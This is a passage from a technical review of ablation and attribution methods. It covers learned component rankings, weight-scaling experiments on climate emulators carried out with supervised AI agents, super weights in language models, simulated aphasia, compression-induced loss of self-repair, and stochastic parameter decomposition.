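They therefore add a second score, *compactness*. It measures how often the correct answer beats the alternative and uses a logarithmic scale for circuit size, so small circuits count as much as large ones.

### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka attribution trains the ranking directly. Each component has one score, which starts at 0, and the model's weights never change. Each training step works as follows.

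1. Draw a random number k between 1 and the number of components minus 1.
2. Turn each score s into a share α = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + c))), choosing c so that the shares add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component set to α × (its computed value) + (1 − α) × (its value on the altered prompt).
4. Measure the margin, backpropagate to the scores, and adjust them to increase it.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their shares are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. The order is the same for every k, so smaller circuits are contained in larger ones, and one training run gives a ranking for all sizes.

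Stopping training after one simple gradient step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training adjusts each score while other components are partly removed, so the ranking can partly account for redundancy and other interactions. In Arora and colleagues' tests on additional tasks, training took 2,000 backward passes per task for heads and blocks and 5,000 for neurons, the same number they used for integrated gradients.

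The method is first on MIB's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The size of that lead is misleading because the method is trained to maximize a margin, and CPR rises with that margin without limit. Arora and colleagues also trained rankings with other objectives on ten tasks. The average CPR was 1.67 when they maximized the margin, 1.26 with the standard loss for predicting the next token, and 0.98 with the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Compactness was 0.52 or 0.53 for all three objectives, so most of the differences in CPR had little to do with finding small circuits that get the answer right.

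The learned ranking often scores only slightly better than integrated gradients on compactness, and sometimes worse. For neurons on one test of subject–verb agreement, integrated gradients scored 0.69 and the learned ranking 0.62. Drawing small values of k more often during training raised the learned ranking's score to 0.70, a much smaller improvement than the leaderboard suggests.

Arora and colleagues compared the methods' rankings and found that the rankings differed mainly on MLP blocks. The better methods agreed fairly well with one another on these blocks, while the weaker gradient methods agreed with the better ones only on attention heads.

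The ranking of methods also changed when Arora and colleagues set the removed components to zero instead of patching them. Matryoshka attribution still did well, but the gradient methods that had done well with patching did much worse. AttnLRP, a relative of RelP, now did far better than expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that uses random points on the path. One possible reason is that rules like the one for GELU are exact when the new value is zero, whereas integrated gradients follows a path towards the altered prompt. Benchmark results for one replacement value are therefore a poor guide to choosing a proxy for a different replacement value.

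### Checking a proxy against real ablations

Kramár and colleagues use the gradient ranking as a filter. They patch the top components one at a time, in ranked order, to measure each one's actual effect. This catches every false positive among them, because patching a component that only looked important has no effect.

Missed components are harder to find. Suppose a researcher patches 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from the lower part of the ranking and none has a large effect. The researcher can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the neurons there have a large effect. But 0.3% of 350,208 neurons is more than 1,000, and a circuit could easily have fewer than that.

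Kramár and colleagues therefore patch many random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. Every run provides evidence about all the components, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. In their examples, they set aside the top 1,024 components and compute this limit for the rest at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%.

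This check assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can miss redundant pairs. If each subset includes 1% of the components, both members of a given pair appear in only one subset in 10,000. Finding these pairs requires removing the known components and then ranking the rest again, as Gong and colleagues did for the backup heads.

The sample of real ablations should use the same replacement value as the final experiment. It should include MLP blocks, attention heads and neurons separately, because a good correlation for heads can hide a bad one for MLP blocks. The check also has to be repeated for each new model, because RelP did much worse on Qwen2-7B than on GPT-2.

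Even real single patches aren't a perfect reference. Head 9.6 is one of the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and Matryoshka attribution ranks it highly. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, integrated gradients and real patching both placed it among the least important components, probably because other heads make up for its loss. A proxy that matched single patches perfectly would also have ranked it too low, so researchers should also ablate the top-ranked components together and compare the damage with that from ablating matched random sets.

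## Scaling and zeroing weights in climate emulators

Researchers can scale or zero a model's weights instead of its activations. A climate emulator reuses the same weights at each of thousands of time steps, so an edit that looks harmless after one step can ruin the run several simulated months later.

Dmitrii Pantiukhin and colleagues at the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany measured the immediate and later effects of such edits in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*. Language-model agents ran the tests under human supervision. Most of the models were *emulators*, neural networks that predict the next state of the atmosphere or ocean without the flow equations that hybrid models solve.

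### One group of weights at a time

The team studied ACE2-ERA5 in most detail. This emulator from the Allen Institute for AI was trained on ERA5, a widely used reanalysis. It has 456 million weights and predicts 50 global fields, such as temperature or humidity at one level, six hours ahead. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report in *ACE2* that it simulates about 1,500 years per day on one graphics processor, or 25 steps per second. At that speed, changing each weight separately and running a single step each time would take about seven months. The results would also be hard to use, because the weights aren't labeled as belonging to wind or rain.

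Pantiukhin and colleagues therefore grouped the weights by network part. ACE2-ERA5 encodes its input fields, passes them through eight blocks and decodes the result. Each block has a filter that works on global wave patterns, a local shortcut, and a layer that mixes features at each grid point. The 35 groups are the 24 parts inside the blocks, the eight whole blocks, and three other parts, including the *direct input link*, a shortcut that takes the input fields straight to the decoder.

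Grouping weights by model component makes the test feasible, but a component may have several functions. Weights in the same group may have opposite effects, which can cancel when all the weights change together.

For each group, the researchers multiplied the weights W by a factor α and left everything else alone. They used 11 values of α from 0 to 2, where 0 is ablation, 0.5 halves the weights and 0.9 reduces them by 10%. They then ran one six-hour forecast with the edited weights and compared it with the unedited one:

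response = average over the 50 fields of (typical difference between the two forecasts / standard deviation of the field)

The typical difference is the root-mean-square difference over the globe. With two starting dates, this takes 35 × 11 × 2 = 770 edited steps, or about half a minute at the speed above. The team calls the resulting map of responses a *weight atlas*.

Zeroing the direct input link gave the largest response, 0.73. Zeroing the last block gave 0.41, and zeroing each of the other seven blocks gave between 0.08 and 0.14. On four dates in 2001, the 35 groups ranked in almost the same order as on the original dates in 1979 (rank correlation 0.998).

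If the forecast responded linearly, removing a group and doubling it would have effects of equal size. The two effects were nearly equal for the direct input link, but in four groups from the encoder and the last block, removal had 2.1 to 5.0 times the effect of doubling. The ranking can also depend on α. In six related atmosphere models, the direct input link ranked first when the researchers reduced weights by 10% or 50%, but in only three of them when weights were set to zero.

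### A random change of the same size

A large response might mean that a group's trained values matter a great deal. It might also mean that the forecast is sensitive to any disturbance at that point in the network. To separate the two, the researchers compared each scaling with a matched random control:

scaled weights = W − 0.1 W

randomly changed weights = W + 0.1 ‖W‖ · R / ‖R‖

R is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and ‖W‖ is the size of W, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Both changes have size 0.1 ‖W‖.

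Suppose a group has only two weights, 3 and 4, so its size is 5, and it outputs 3x1 + 4x2. Scaling by 0.9 changes the weights by −0.3 and −0.4, which is a change of size 0.5. A random change of the same size might be +0.4 and −0.3. If both inputs are 1, scaling changes the output by −0.7 and the random change by only +0.1. If x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, scaling changes it by +0.1 and the random change by +0.7. Scaling therefore has a large effect when the weights' contributions to the output add up on typical inputs, and a small one when they mostly cancel.

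The team made this comparison in 20 model components, usually with three random changes per group. A component here is a whole network, such as the ocean half of a coupled model. The table gives the median over the groups in some of these components.

| Component | Effect of scaling by 0.9, relative to a random change |
|---|---|
| HiRO-ACE v1 (atmosphere) | 0.49 |
| GraphCast-small (atmosphere) | about 0.7 |
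| ACE2-ERA5 (atmosphere) | 1.00 |
| NeuralGCM 1.4° (atmosphere) | about 2 |
| DLESyM v1.0 (ocean) | 4.5 |
| DLESyM v1.1 (ocean) | 6.7 |

Overall, scaling a typical group did more than a random change in 9 components, about as much in 6 and less in 5.

Without the control, a study of any of these components would have produced a plausible list of important parts, but for about half of the components, most of the list would have shown only where the network is sensitive to disturbance. Individual groups can still stand out. For the temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 km, scaling ACE2-ERA5's direct input link had 5.4 times the effect of a random change, while scaling the filter in block 4 had 0.79 times the effect.

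The language-model studies instead removed other heads or neurons as a control, which shows whether a part matters more than other parts. Randomly changing the same part shows whether its trained values matter more than noise of the same size, and a convincing ablation study needs both controls.

These ratios are for a 10% reduction, so they don't transfer directly to full ablation. To match a removal, the random change would have to be as large as the weights themselves, which might change the ratios.

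A ratio above 1 is also weak evidence that a direction is special, because a random change to millions of weights will almost certainly miss the most damaging directions. When the researchers searched for the most damaging changes of a given size, scaling typically had only 2% of the largest effect they found in ACE2-ERA5 and 0.3% in the atmosphere network of DLESyM v1.0.

### Recognizing a group by its effects

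The team also recorded how each edit changed the 50 fields in six regions, from the tropics to the poles, and called the pattern a *fingerprint*. They removed seven groups that duplicated others when zeroed, leaving 28. With the weights halved, the fingerprints from 1979 correctly identified all 28 groups on new dates in 2001.

The random controls cast doubt on whether this result shows that each group has its own function. Randomly changing a group's weights also produced a repeatable fingerprint, which identified 26 to 28 of the 28 groups on new dates. But when the researchers matched fingerprints from scaling with those from random changes, they identified only 3 to 9 groups. The fingerprint therefore depends on how the weights were changed as well as on the group, so it can't be read as a description of what the group does.

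### From six hours to a year

To test whether the atlas predicts effects on climate, Pantiukhin and colleagues scaled six groups by 0.9 and by 1.1 and ran ACE2-ERA5 for a year from four starting dates. They did 100 runs in total, including those of the unedited model and the controls. They made 41 predictions about the edits beforehand, and 12 came true.

One successful prediction was that weakening the direct input link would cool the tropical lower atmosphere by at least 1 °C in the first month, and that strengthening the link would warm it by at least as much. The atlas was often right about which fields would change most on the first day and in which direction, but mostly wrong about which regions and spatial scales would change most.

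The score of 12 out of 41 is a little harsh, since a prediction failed if any of its checks failed, and 130 of the 226 checks passed. It is also better than chance, because an average of only 4.7 predictions came true when the researchers assigned each group's predictions to a different group. But many of the predictions concerned only the first day or month, which should have been easy to predict.

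The fingerprints give clearer evidence of how quickly the atlas goes out of date. In a separate test of all 35 groups from one starting date, the six-hour fingerprints identified 31 groups on the first day but only 3 from the average of the first month. The edits were still affecting the climate, since 33 of the 35 shifted the yearly average by more than tiny perturbations of the unedited model did, but the pattern of change was different from the one after six hours.

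Random changes of the same size shifted the yearly climate about as much as scaling did, with a median ratio of 0.99. In this model, the ratio was already 1.00 after six hours, so the yearly result doesn't show that an initial difference faded. DLESyM would be a better model for that test, because after one step, scaling its weights had several times the effect of a random change.

A month-long run was a far better proxy for the yearly average than a single step. For the six groups with four starting dates, the first-month patterns correctly identified every edit in the yearly averages. That month is part of the yearly average, but only one twelfth of it. ACE2-ERA5 simulates a month in about five seconds, so there is little reason to rely on a single step.

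Emulator developers face the same problem during training. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained ACE2 to minimize its error over 12 hours, but they chose between versions of the network using five-year runs, because a low short-term error doesn't guarantee a realistic climate. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about short forecasts in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. They trained NeuralGCM to predict up to a few days ahead and regard its realistic multi-year simulations as strong evidence that this is a good way to learn climate, although only 22 of their 37 forty-year simulations stayed stable. The two views are compatible, because training on a huge number of short forecasts can give a good climate on average without making the effect of a particular edit predictable.

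### Carbon dioxide and the limits of a six-hour test

ACE2 also receives the global CO2 concentration as an input. Changing it barely affected a six-hour forecast by ACE2-ERA5, so a short test would make this input look unimportant. Pantiukhin and colleagues then held CO2 at its 1979 level in ACE2-SHiELD, a version trained on a physical model's output. They measured the trend in 500 hPa geopotential, which rises as the air below that level warms. Holding CO2 fixed reduced the 1995–2014 trend by about 86%, from 32.5 to 4.5 m²/s² per decade.

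The comparison isn't exact because the two tests used different versions of the model. Still, an effect too small to notice in one step can add up over the roughly 29,000 steps in 20 years.

The long run shows how much the network depends on CO2, but that dependence is physically wrong. These simulations take the sea-surface temperature as given, and the warming sea should produce most of the near-surface air warming. But when Watt-Meyer and colleagues fixed CO2 at its 1940 level and let the sea warm as it really did, ACE2-SHiELD lost much of its surface warming. A network they trained without CO2 input warmed only somewhat less than it should have. As with retraining after pixel removal, the new network could get the same information from the remaining inputs.

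Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, trace the fault to the training data, in which CO2 and sea temperature rose together. They ran new physical simulations in which the sea warmed steadily while CO2 jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. An emulator trained partly on these simulations responded realistically both when they warmed the sea by 4 °C without changing CO2 and when they abruptly quadrupled CO2.

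### Repairing NeuralGCM

The atlas can help locate a fault, but only a long run can show whether an edit fixes it. Pantiukhin and colleagues tested edits this way on the hybrid model NeuralGCM. The developers' guide, *Pre-trained model checkpoints*, describes the 1.4° stochastic version as reliable for about six months. In the team's first runs, that version broke down after about four months, as winds near the top of the atmosphere rapidly converged or spread apart.

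To trace this to the learned network, they measured how much small disturbances on the top three levels grew over 24 hours. The growth was 2.29-fold in the full model but only 1.27-fold with the flow solver alone.

The last layer of that network turns 384 numbers into updates for six variables at each level: two wind components, temperature and three forms of water. Each update has its own column of 384 weights, so the top three levels have 18 columns. The six columns for wind contain 2,304 of the model's 11.5 million weights.

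The team restarted the model from a state saved on 2 March 1995 and ran it for up to a year with different edits. They counted a run as unstable once the daily maximum wind divergence on the top two levels passed 0.1.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | unstable on day 41 |
| All 18 columns set to zero | runaway temperatures on day 53 |
| Six wind columns set to zero | wind of 153 m/s, above the limit of 150 |
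| Six wind columns halved | stable for the year, with divergence of at most 0.022 |
| Three random changes of the same size to the six columns | unstable on days 10, 20 and 110 |
| Wind columns of the next three levels down halved | stable for the year |
| Wind columns of levels 11 to 13 halved | unstable on day 39 |

The useful scaling for the six columns was between full ablation and no change. Reducing them by a quarter was too little, and a run with that edit failed in its 20th month. Someone who tested only full ablation would have concluded that the model needs these columns and left them unchanged.

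The random controls support the repair, since none of them kept the model stable for four months. One control isn't enough, because the 110-day run lasted more than two months longer than the unedited model and by itself might have suggested that almost any change helps.

Halving the wind columns of levels 4 to 6 also worked, which suggests that the fault isn't confined to the six columns the team chose. The edit may weaken a feedback that passes through several levels. Zeroing the six wind columns missed the team's wind limit by only 3 m/s, a much less serious failure than the runaway temperatures.

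The edit didn't fix a separate problem, a slow upward drift in surface pressure. According to NeuralGCM's *Checkpoint modifications*, the drift probably comes from the flow solver, where editing the learned weights could not fix it. The developers corrected it by holding the global average of the logarithm of surface pressure constant. With both changes, six runs from 1995 and one from 2015 lasted for the 5 to 11 years that the team simulated.

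In a further 20-year test, all six edited runs kept their monthly global averages within broad physical limits, while none of the six unedited runs did so for more than four years. The team set these limits after seeing the runs, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. Slow drift is a more serious concern. In one of the six earlier runs from 1995, which differed only in their random seed, the lower stratosphere cooled to about 200 K, compared with about 211 K in ERA5.

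### A warm Arctic and a cold drift

DLESyM couples an atmosphere network to an ocean network. Its default setup made the Arctic 5.8 to 7.1 °C too warm near the surface. The DLESyM release includes several versions of each network, so Pantiukhin and colleagues could swap one at a time. Swapping the ocean network removed most of the extra warming, while swapping the atmosphere network made almost no difference.

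They then used four saved time steps to recalculate the weights in the last part of the default ocean network, and subtracted part of its average warming tendency. This lowered the global error in near-surface temperature by 35% to 38% in five multi-year runs. Three random changes of the same size pushed the model outside physical limits within six months.

The side effects were considerable. Each edited run failed between 9 and 26 of 80 climate checks. In summer, European seas became about 0.5 °C colder and the air over the Sahel became drier, and both changes moved the model further from ERA5. All the runs fell within the model's training years, so it is unknown how well the edit works in other years.

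Pangu-Weather wrongly cooled by 0.034 °C per day when each forecast became the input for the next. The team found that the forecasts gradually lost fine detail and that smoother inputs made the model cool faster. They calculated a single adjustment of 384 numbers and added it to each of the 16 rows of output weights for near-surface temperature. This reduced the average error at day 60 from −2.09 to −0.78 °C. The edit typically removed 59% of the error, compared with 9% to 19% for three random changes.

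Outside the training years, adding the same small temperature increase to every forecast reduced the drift more than the edit did. In ten-day forecasts for 2020 to 2023, this constant correction reduced the drift by 42% and the edit reduced it by 27%. For 1957 to 1960, the figures were 59% and 56%. An edit can therefore be much better than a random change and still be no better than a correction that needs no knowledge of the network.

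The three repairs are also the best of a larger set of attempts. In seven other weather models, no edit improved ten-day forecasts enough to meet the team's criteria. In ACE2-ERA5, reducing the weights of the first block by a quarter lowered the error in tropical rainfall by 0.094 mm per day. This would have looked like a success without the comparison to two random changes, which lowered the error by 0.172 and 0.177 mm per day.

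### What agents change about testing

Much of this work is manual. The atlas covers 497 groups of weights in 21 components, and the models use different code, grids and input formats. For each model, someone has to load the weights, define the groups, write the test, check the output and rerun whatever went wrong.

Human researchers set the questions, proposed most of the hypotheses and edits, and chose which layers to examine. Claude Opus 5.5 ran simulations and supervised the other agents. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon searched the literature, reviewed results and drafted text, and Claude Fable 5.2 made independent predictions. For each confirmatory test, one agent fixed the predictions, a second reviewed the procedure before the runs started, and a third scored the predictions. Other co-author groups repeated the NeuralGCM and DLESyM edits.

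These checks caught a wrong assumption about how ACE2-ERA5 stores its filters, which forced the team to repeat a benchmark. They also showed that two NeuralGCM runs with the same random seed had drifted apart within a month, so the team had to treat them as separate runs. The team didn't compare agents with people doing the same work, so the amount of labour saved is unknown.

Agents make it easier to include the parts of a study that people tend to leave out, such as random controls, predictions written in advance and independent scoring. They don't reduce the number of possible tests. Apart from whole blocks, the atlas changes one group at a time, so it can miss redundancy like that of the backup heads in GPT-2. Without the whole-block groups, ACE2-ERA5 has 27 groups, which form 351 pairs. Simulating one year for every pair would take less than six hours on one graphics processor, but doing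 the same for every subset would take about 245 years.

Agents also can't supply more weather history, because there is only one record of the past to compare with, and most of it is already in the training data. In ACE2-ERA5, the error in Arctic summer temperature was so small compared with natural variability that the team couldn't have detected an improvement.

Agents also make it easier to find an edit that works by luck. In DLWP, an older emulator, the unedited model was 8.11 °C too cold in its second year. A carefully designed edit reduced this error to 1.28 °C. One random edit of the same size reduced it to 1.29 °C, and another increased it to 11.39 °C. If agents try hundreds of edits, some will do as well by chance. The more edits they try, the more controls and unused test dates are needed.

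## Removing single weights from language models

Large language models have too many weights to test each one separately. At one second per test, removing each of 8 billion weights in turn would take about 250 years, and removing every pair would take about a trillion years. Researchers instead estimate the damage from each removal, look for signs of important weights in the activations, or divide the weights into parts that are easier to test.

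### Estimating damage from curvature

Engineers faced this problem around 1990, when they wanted to *prune* networks, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller and faster. If L is the training loss and δ is a list of changes to the weights, then

change in L ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ

where g is the gradient and H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives. Its entry H_ij is how much the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where g is close to zero, so a first-order estimate would give almost no damage for any weight. The damage has to come from the curvature term.

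*Optimal Brain Damage*, which Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published in 1990, ignores every entry of H off the diagonal. Deleting weight q means δ_q = −w_q, with no other changes, so

damage score of q = ½ H_qq w_q²

*Optimal Brain Surgeon*, by Babak Hassibi and David Stork, uses the whole table and lets the remaining weights adjust to limit the damage. It looks for the δ that minimizes ½ δᵀHδ while keeping δ_q = −w_q. At that minimum, Hδ must be zero in every position except q, so δ is a multiple of column q of the inverse table H⁻¹. Choosing the multiple that makes δ_q = −w_q gives

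surgeon score of q = ½ w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq

Suppose two weights both equal 1 and receive nearly the same input, so that H has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. The damage score of each is 0.5. The surgeon score is only 0.095, because the method raises the other weight from 1 to 1.9 when it deletes one, which makes up for most of the deleted weight's contribution.

Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon always rank two weights in the same order, but they can disagree when there are three. If the third weight is 0.7, with a curvature of 1 and no connection to the others, both methods give it a score of 0.245. Optimal Brain Damage would delete this weight first, while Optimal Brain Surgeon would first delete one of the original pair.

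Adding up damage scores also misses interactions between weights. Deleting both weights of the pair without any adjustment increases the loss by ½(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9, but their damage scores add up to 1.

For 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it for a whole language model. Current pruning methods work on one layer at a time. Wanda, the method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), uses

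score = |weight| × typical size of its input

and deletes the lowest-scoring weights for each output of the layer. It needs only a few sample texts and no gradients. Deleting a weight w with input x changes the layer's output by wx, so Wanda gives the same ranking as Optimal Brain Damage applied to the error in that output. SparseGPT, also from 2023, similarly applies the surgeon's formula to one layer at a time and adjusts the remaining weights.

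### One weight that ruins a model

Most weights matter very little individually. Pruning methods can often delete a third or more of them without retraining. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an extreme exception, which they call a *super weight*. Their main example is in Llama-7B, an open model from Meta.

| Weights deleted from Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
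|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| The super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better. The intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4% after "Summer is hot. Winter is". Without the super weight, the most likely next token is "the", at 9.0%.

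The average accuracy understates the damage because most of the tests are multiple choice, where guessing gives 25% or 50% accuracy. On LAMBADA, where the model has to produce the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

### Finding super weights from activations

The super weight of Llama-7B is in the MLP block of layer 2. It belongs to the *down-projection*, the matrix that converts the block's internal activations into the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Each of those numbers is a sum:

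y_j = w_j1 x_1 + w_j2 x_2 + …

If an input x_k and the weight w_jk are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum and y_j becomes huge. Yu and colleagues therefore run one prompt through the model and record the largest input and output of every layer's down-projection. In Llama-7B, both spike in layer 2, at input 7003 and output 3968, so the super weight is w_3968,7003. Each pass finds one weight, so to find others they delete it and repeat until the spikes have mostly disappeared.

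"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" lists super weights for nine models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3 families. Four of the models have only one, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Most are in the first few layers, but one is in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which contradicts the paper's statement that super weights always occur in early layers.

Testing weights at random would almost certainly miss a super weight. Llama-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, so testing a million of them at one per second would take 12 days and have a 0.015% chance of including the super weight. Reaching a 50% chance would take more than a century.

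If deleting a random thousandth of the weights normally does little harm, testing weights in groups would be far quicker than testing them one at a time. A researcher could divide the weights into 1,000 groups, find the group whose removal ruins the model, and keep halving that group until one weight is left, which would take a little over 1,000 tests. This works only because removing the super weight alone is enough to ruin the model. It would usually miss redundant pairs, where the model fails only if both weights are removed.

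### Why a single weight can matter so much

The down-projection's huge output stays the same size in the residual stream through the later layers. Deleting the super weight shrinks this output by 75%. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about two fifths of the loss. The true share may be smaller, because two of the seven scores after restoration match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Perplexity was still 721 with the activation restored.

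Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, proposes that such outliers work with the model's normalization steps to rescale everything else. Suppose the stream at one token has 4,096 numbers, one of them 1,000 and the rest about 1. Normalization divides them all by their typical size (the root mean square), which is about 16, so the ordinary numbers shrink to 0.06. If the outlier falls by 75% to 250, the typical size is about 4 and the ordinary numbers become 0.25. Every later block that reads this token then receives these numbers at about four times their normal size.

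Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all of them. It went from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 10 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so that test alone would badly understate the damage.

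Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found no effect. They conclude that some language models have no super weights. But they didn't search these five models for activation spikes, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that deleting very large weights can be harmless. The result is therefore stronger evidence that size is a poor way to find super weights than that these models have none.

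In their other experiment, training only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights of OLMo-1B, with the rest frozen, reduced its accuracy on the science questions from 60.7% to about 25%, which is no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once. Weights that are essential to a model may therefore be poor ones to change when editing it.

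### Lesions and human aphasia

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged weight matrices in five models with about 1 billion parameters each and examined what kinds of errors followed. In each test they chose one of seven matrices in one layer, four from the attention heads and three from the MLP block, and set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero.

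The damaged models answered 20 prompts, which included requests to describe a scene or repeat a word. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each answer for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. It scored 112,426 answers this way, along with 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. MLP damage produced vague, formulaic and off-topic text more often. This difference is real but small. A classifier given the symptoms of one lesion correctly identified whether it was in an attention head or an MLP block about 55% of the time on models it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

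The human texts had a very different mix of symptoms. Their meaning was unclear in 45.2% of cases, compared with 14.4% for the damaged models. The models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of cases, compared with 10.9% for the human texts. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia reflects how the brain is organized and isn't an inevitable result of disrupting language.

Their baseline weakens this argument. On the open-ended prompts, the rate of repetition, stock phrases and off-topic remarks averaged 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones, so most of the difference from humans existed before any damage. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetitive loops.

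Roll and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on replacing weights with zero. In one model, Gemma 3 1B, they replaced weights with averages instead and compared simple features of the text, such as its length and variety. They then measured how closely the contrast between attention and MLP damage matched the contrast under zeroing, using a score where 1 means a perfect match.

| Replacement value | Size relative to the deleted weights | Match with zeroing |
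|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole matrix | 0.2% | 0.81 |
| Average of the weight's row | 2.5% | 0.38 |
| Average of the weight's column | 4.9% | 0.40 |

The average of the whole matrix is so close to zero that using it is almost the same test as using zero. Row and column averages are also small, but using them changed the pattern considerably. The paper's main text calls the results with averages highly similar, which is true only of the first row.

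Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. This is compatible with the super weight results, because a lesion deletes a super weight only if it includes the right down-projection.

### Compression and lost repair

Compressing a model for ordinary use damages its weights. Pruning deletes some weights, and *quantization* stores weights less precisely, for instance with 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked how much of this damage the rest of a model repairs. They tested the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John".

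Their accounting separates the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose from the drop in the margin between the two names:

drop in margin = contribution lost − repair

The researchers first removed heads until each model had lost a contribution of roughly 0.8. They then repeated the test while preventing the main backup heads and the heads that suppress the answer from adjusting.

| Model | Contribution lost | Drop in margin | Drop with adjustment prevented |
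|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered from all the damage and ended up with slightly larger margins. In the three larger models, 54% to 68% of the damage remained. Recovery dropped abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B parameters rather than declining steadily, but with one trained model per size, it's hard to know how much of the drop is due to size.

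Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference to suppression. In the 410M model, the suppressing heads normally reduce the margin by about 1.1, so they can restore a lot by suppressing it less. In the 12B model, they reduce it by only 0.2. But this doesn't explain the 1B and 1.4B models, where other heads did almost all the repair. The last column shows that the larger models still adjust usefully, since preventing the adjustment makes the damage worse. The researchers suspect that opposing changes elsewhere cancel some of the benefit, but they didn't test this.

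Quantizing the task's main heads to 4 bits gave a similar trend. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% to 98%. In tests that pruned half of all heads, repair declined with model size only when the pruned heads were chosen to include most of the important ones. Random pruning gave no clear trend.

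The paper's subtitle, *Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale*, is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Gupta and colleagues varied the number of quantized heads so that each model would lose about the same contribution. In the 2.8B model, even quantizing 170 heads didn't cause the intended loss of 0.5. A larger model may therefore repair a smaller share of the damage and still lose less from the same compression. The experiments cover only one task, but they show that a small model's tolerance of compression is a poor guide to a larger model's, because some of that tolerance comes from repair.

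### Splitting the weights into removable parts

Neither a single weight nor a whole matrix is necessarily a natural unit of what a model does. *Stochastic parameter decomposition*, or SPD, learns the units instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part outputs u multiplied by the dot product v · x, where x is the part's input. The method looks for parts such that, on any one input, most of them can be shrunk or removed without changing the model's output.

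For every part c and input, a small network predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the part by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full size, and a part with an importance of 0 can end up at any size from nothing to full. Training adjusts the parts and the importance predictions together to minimize

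loss = (mismatch between W and the sum of its parts) + β₁ × (change in output with all parts randomly reduced) + β₂ × (the same, one layer at a time) + β₃ × Σ g_c^p

The constants β₁, β₂ and β₃ weight the terms, and p is a positive power. The last term keeps SPD from marking every part as important and so never removing anything, while the middle two keep it from marking every part as unimportant.

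Reducing parts by random amounts helps expose those that cancel. Suppose one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would miss them. Reducing them by different random amounts does change the output. Backups are harder to detect. If either of two parts is enough, as in y = min(1, x1 + x2), SPD can satisfy its objective by labeling one important and the other unimportant, so its list of important parts may omit the backup.

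Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD only on toy models with known mechanisms. The largest computed 102 simple functions with 51 neurons across three MLP blocks. SPD recovered the expected parts, though in the multi-layer models the result depended somewhat on the random seed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then adapted the method to transformers and applied it to a toy model and GPT-2 small.

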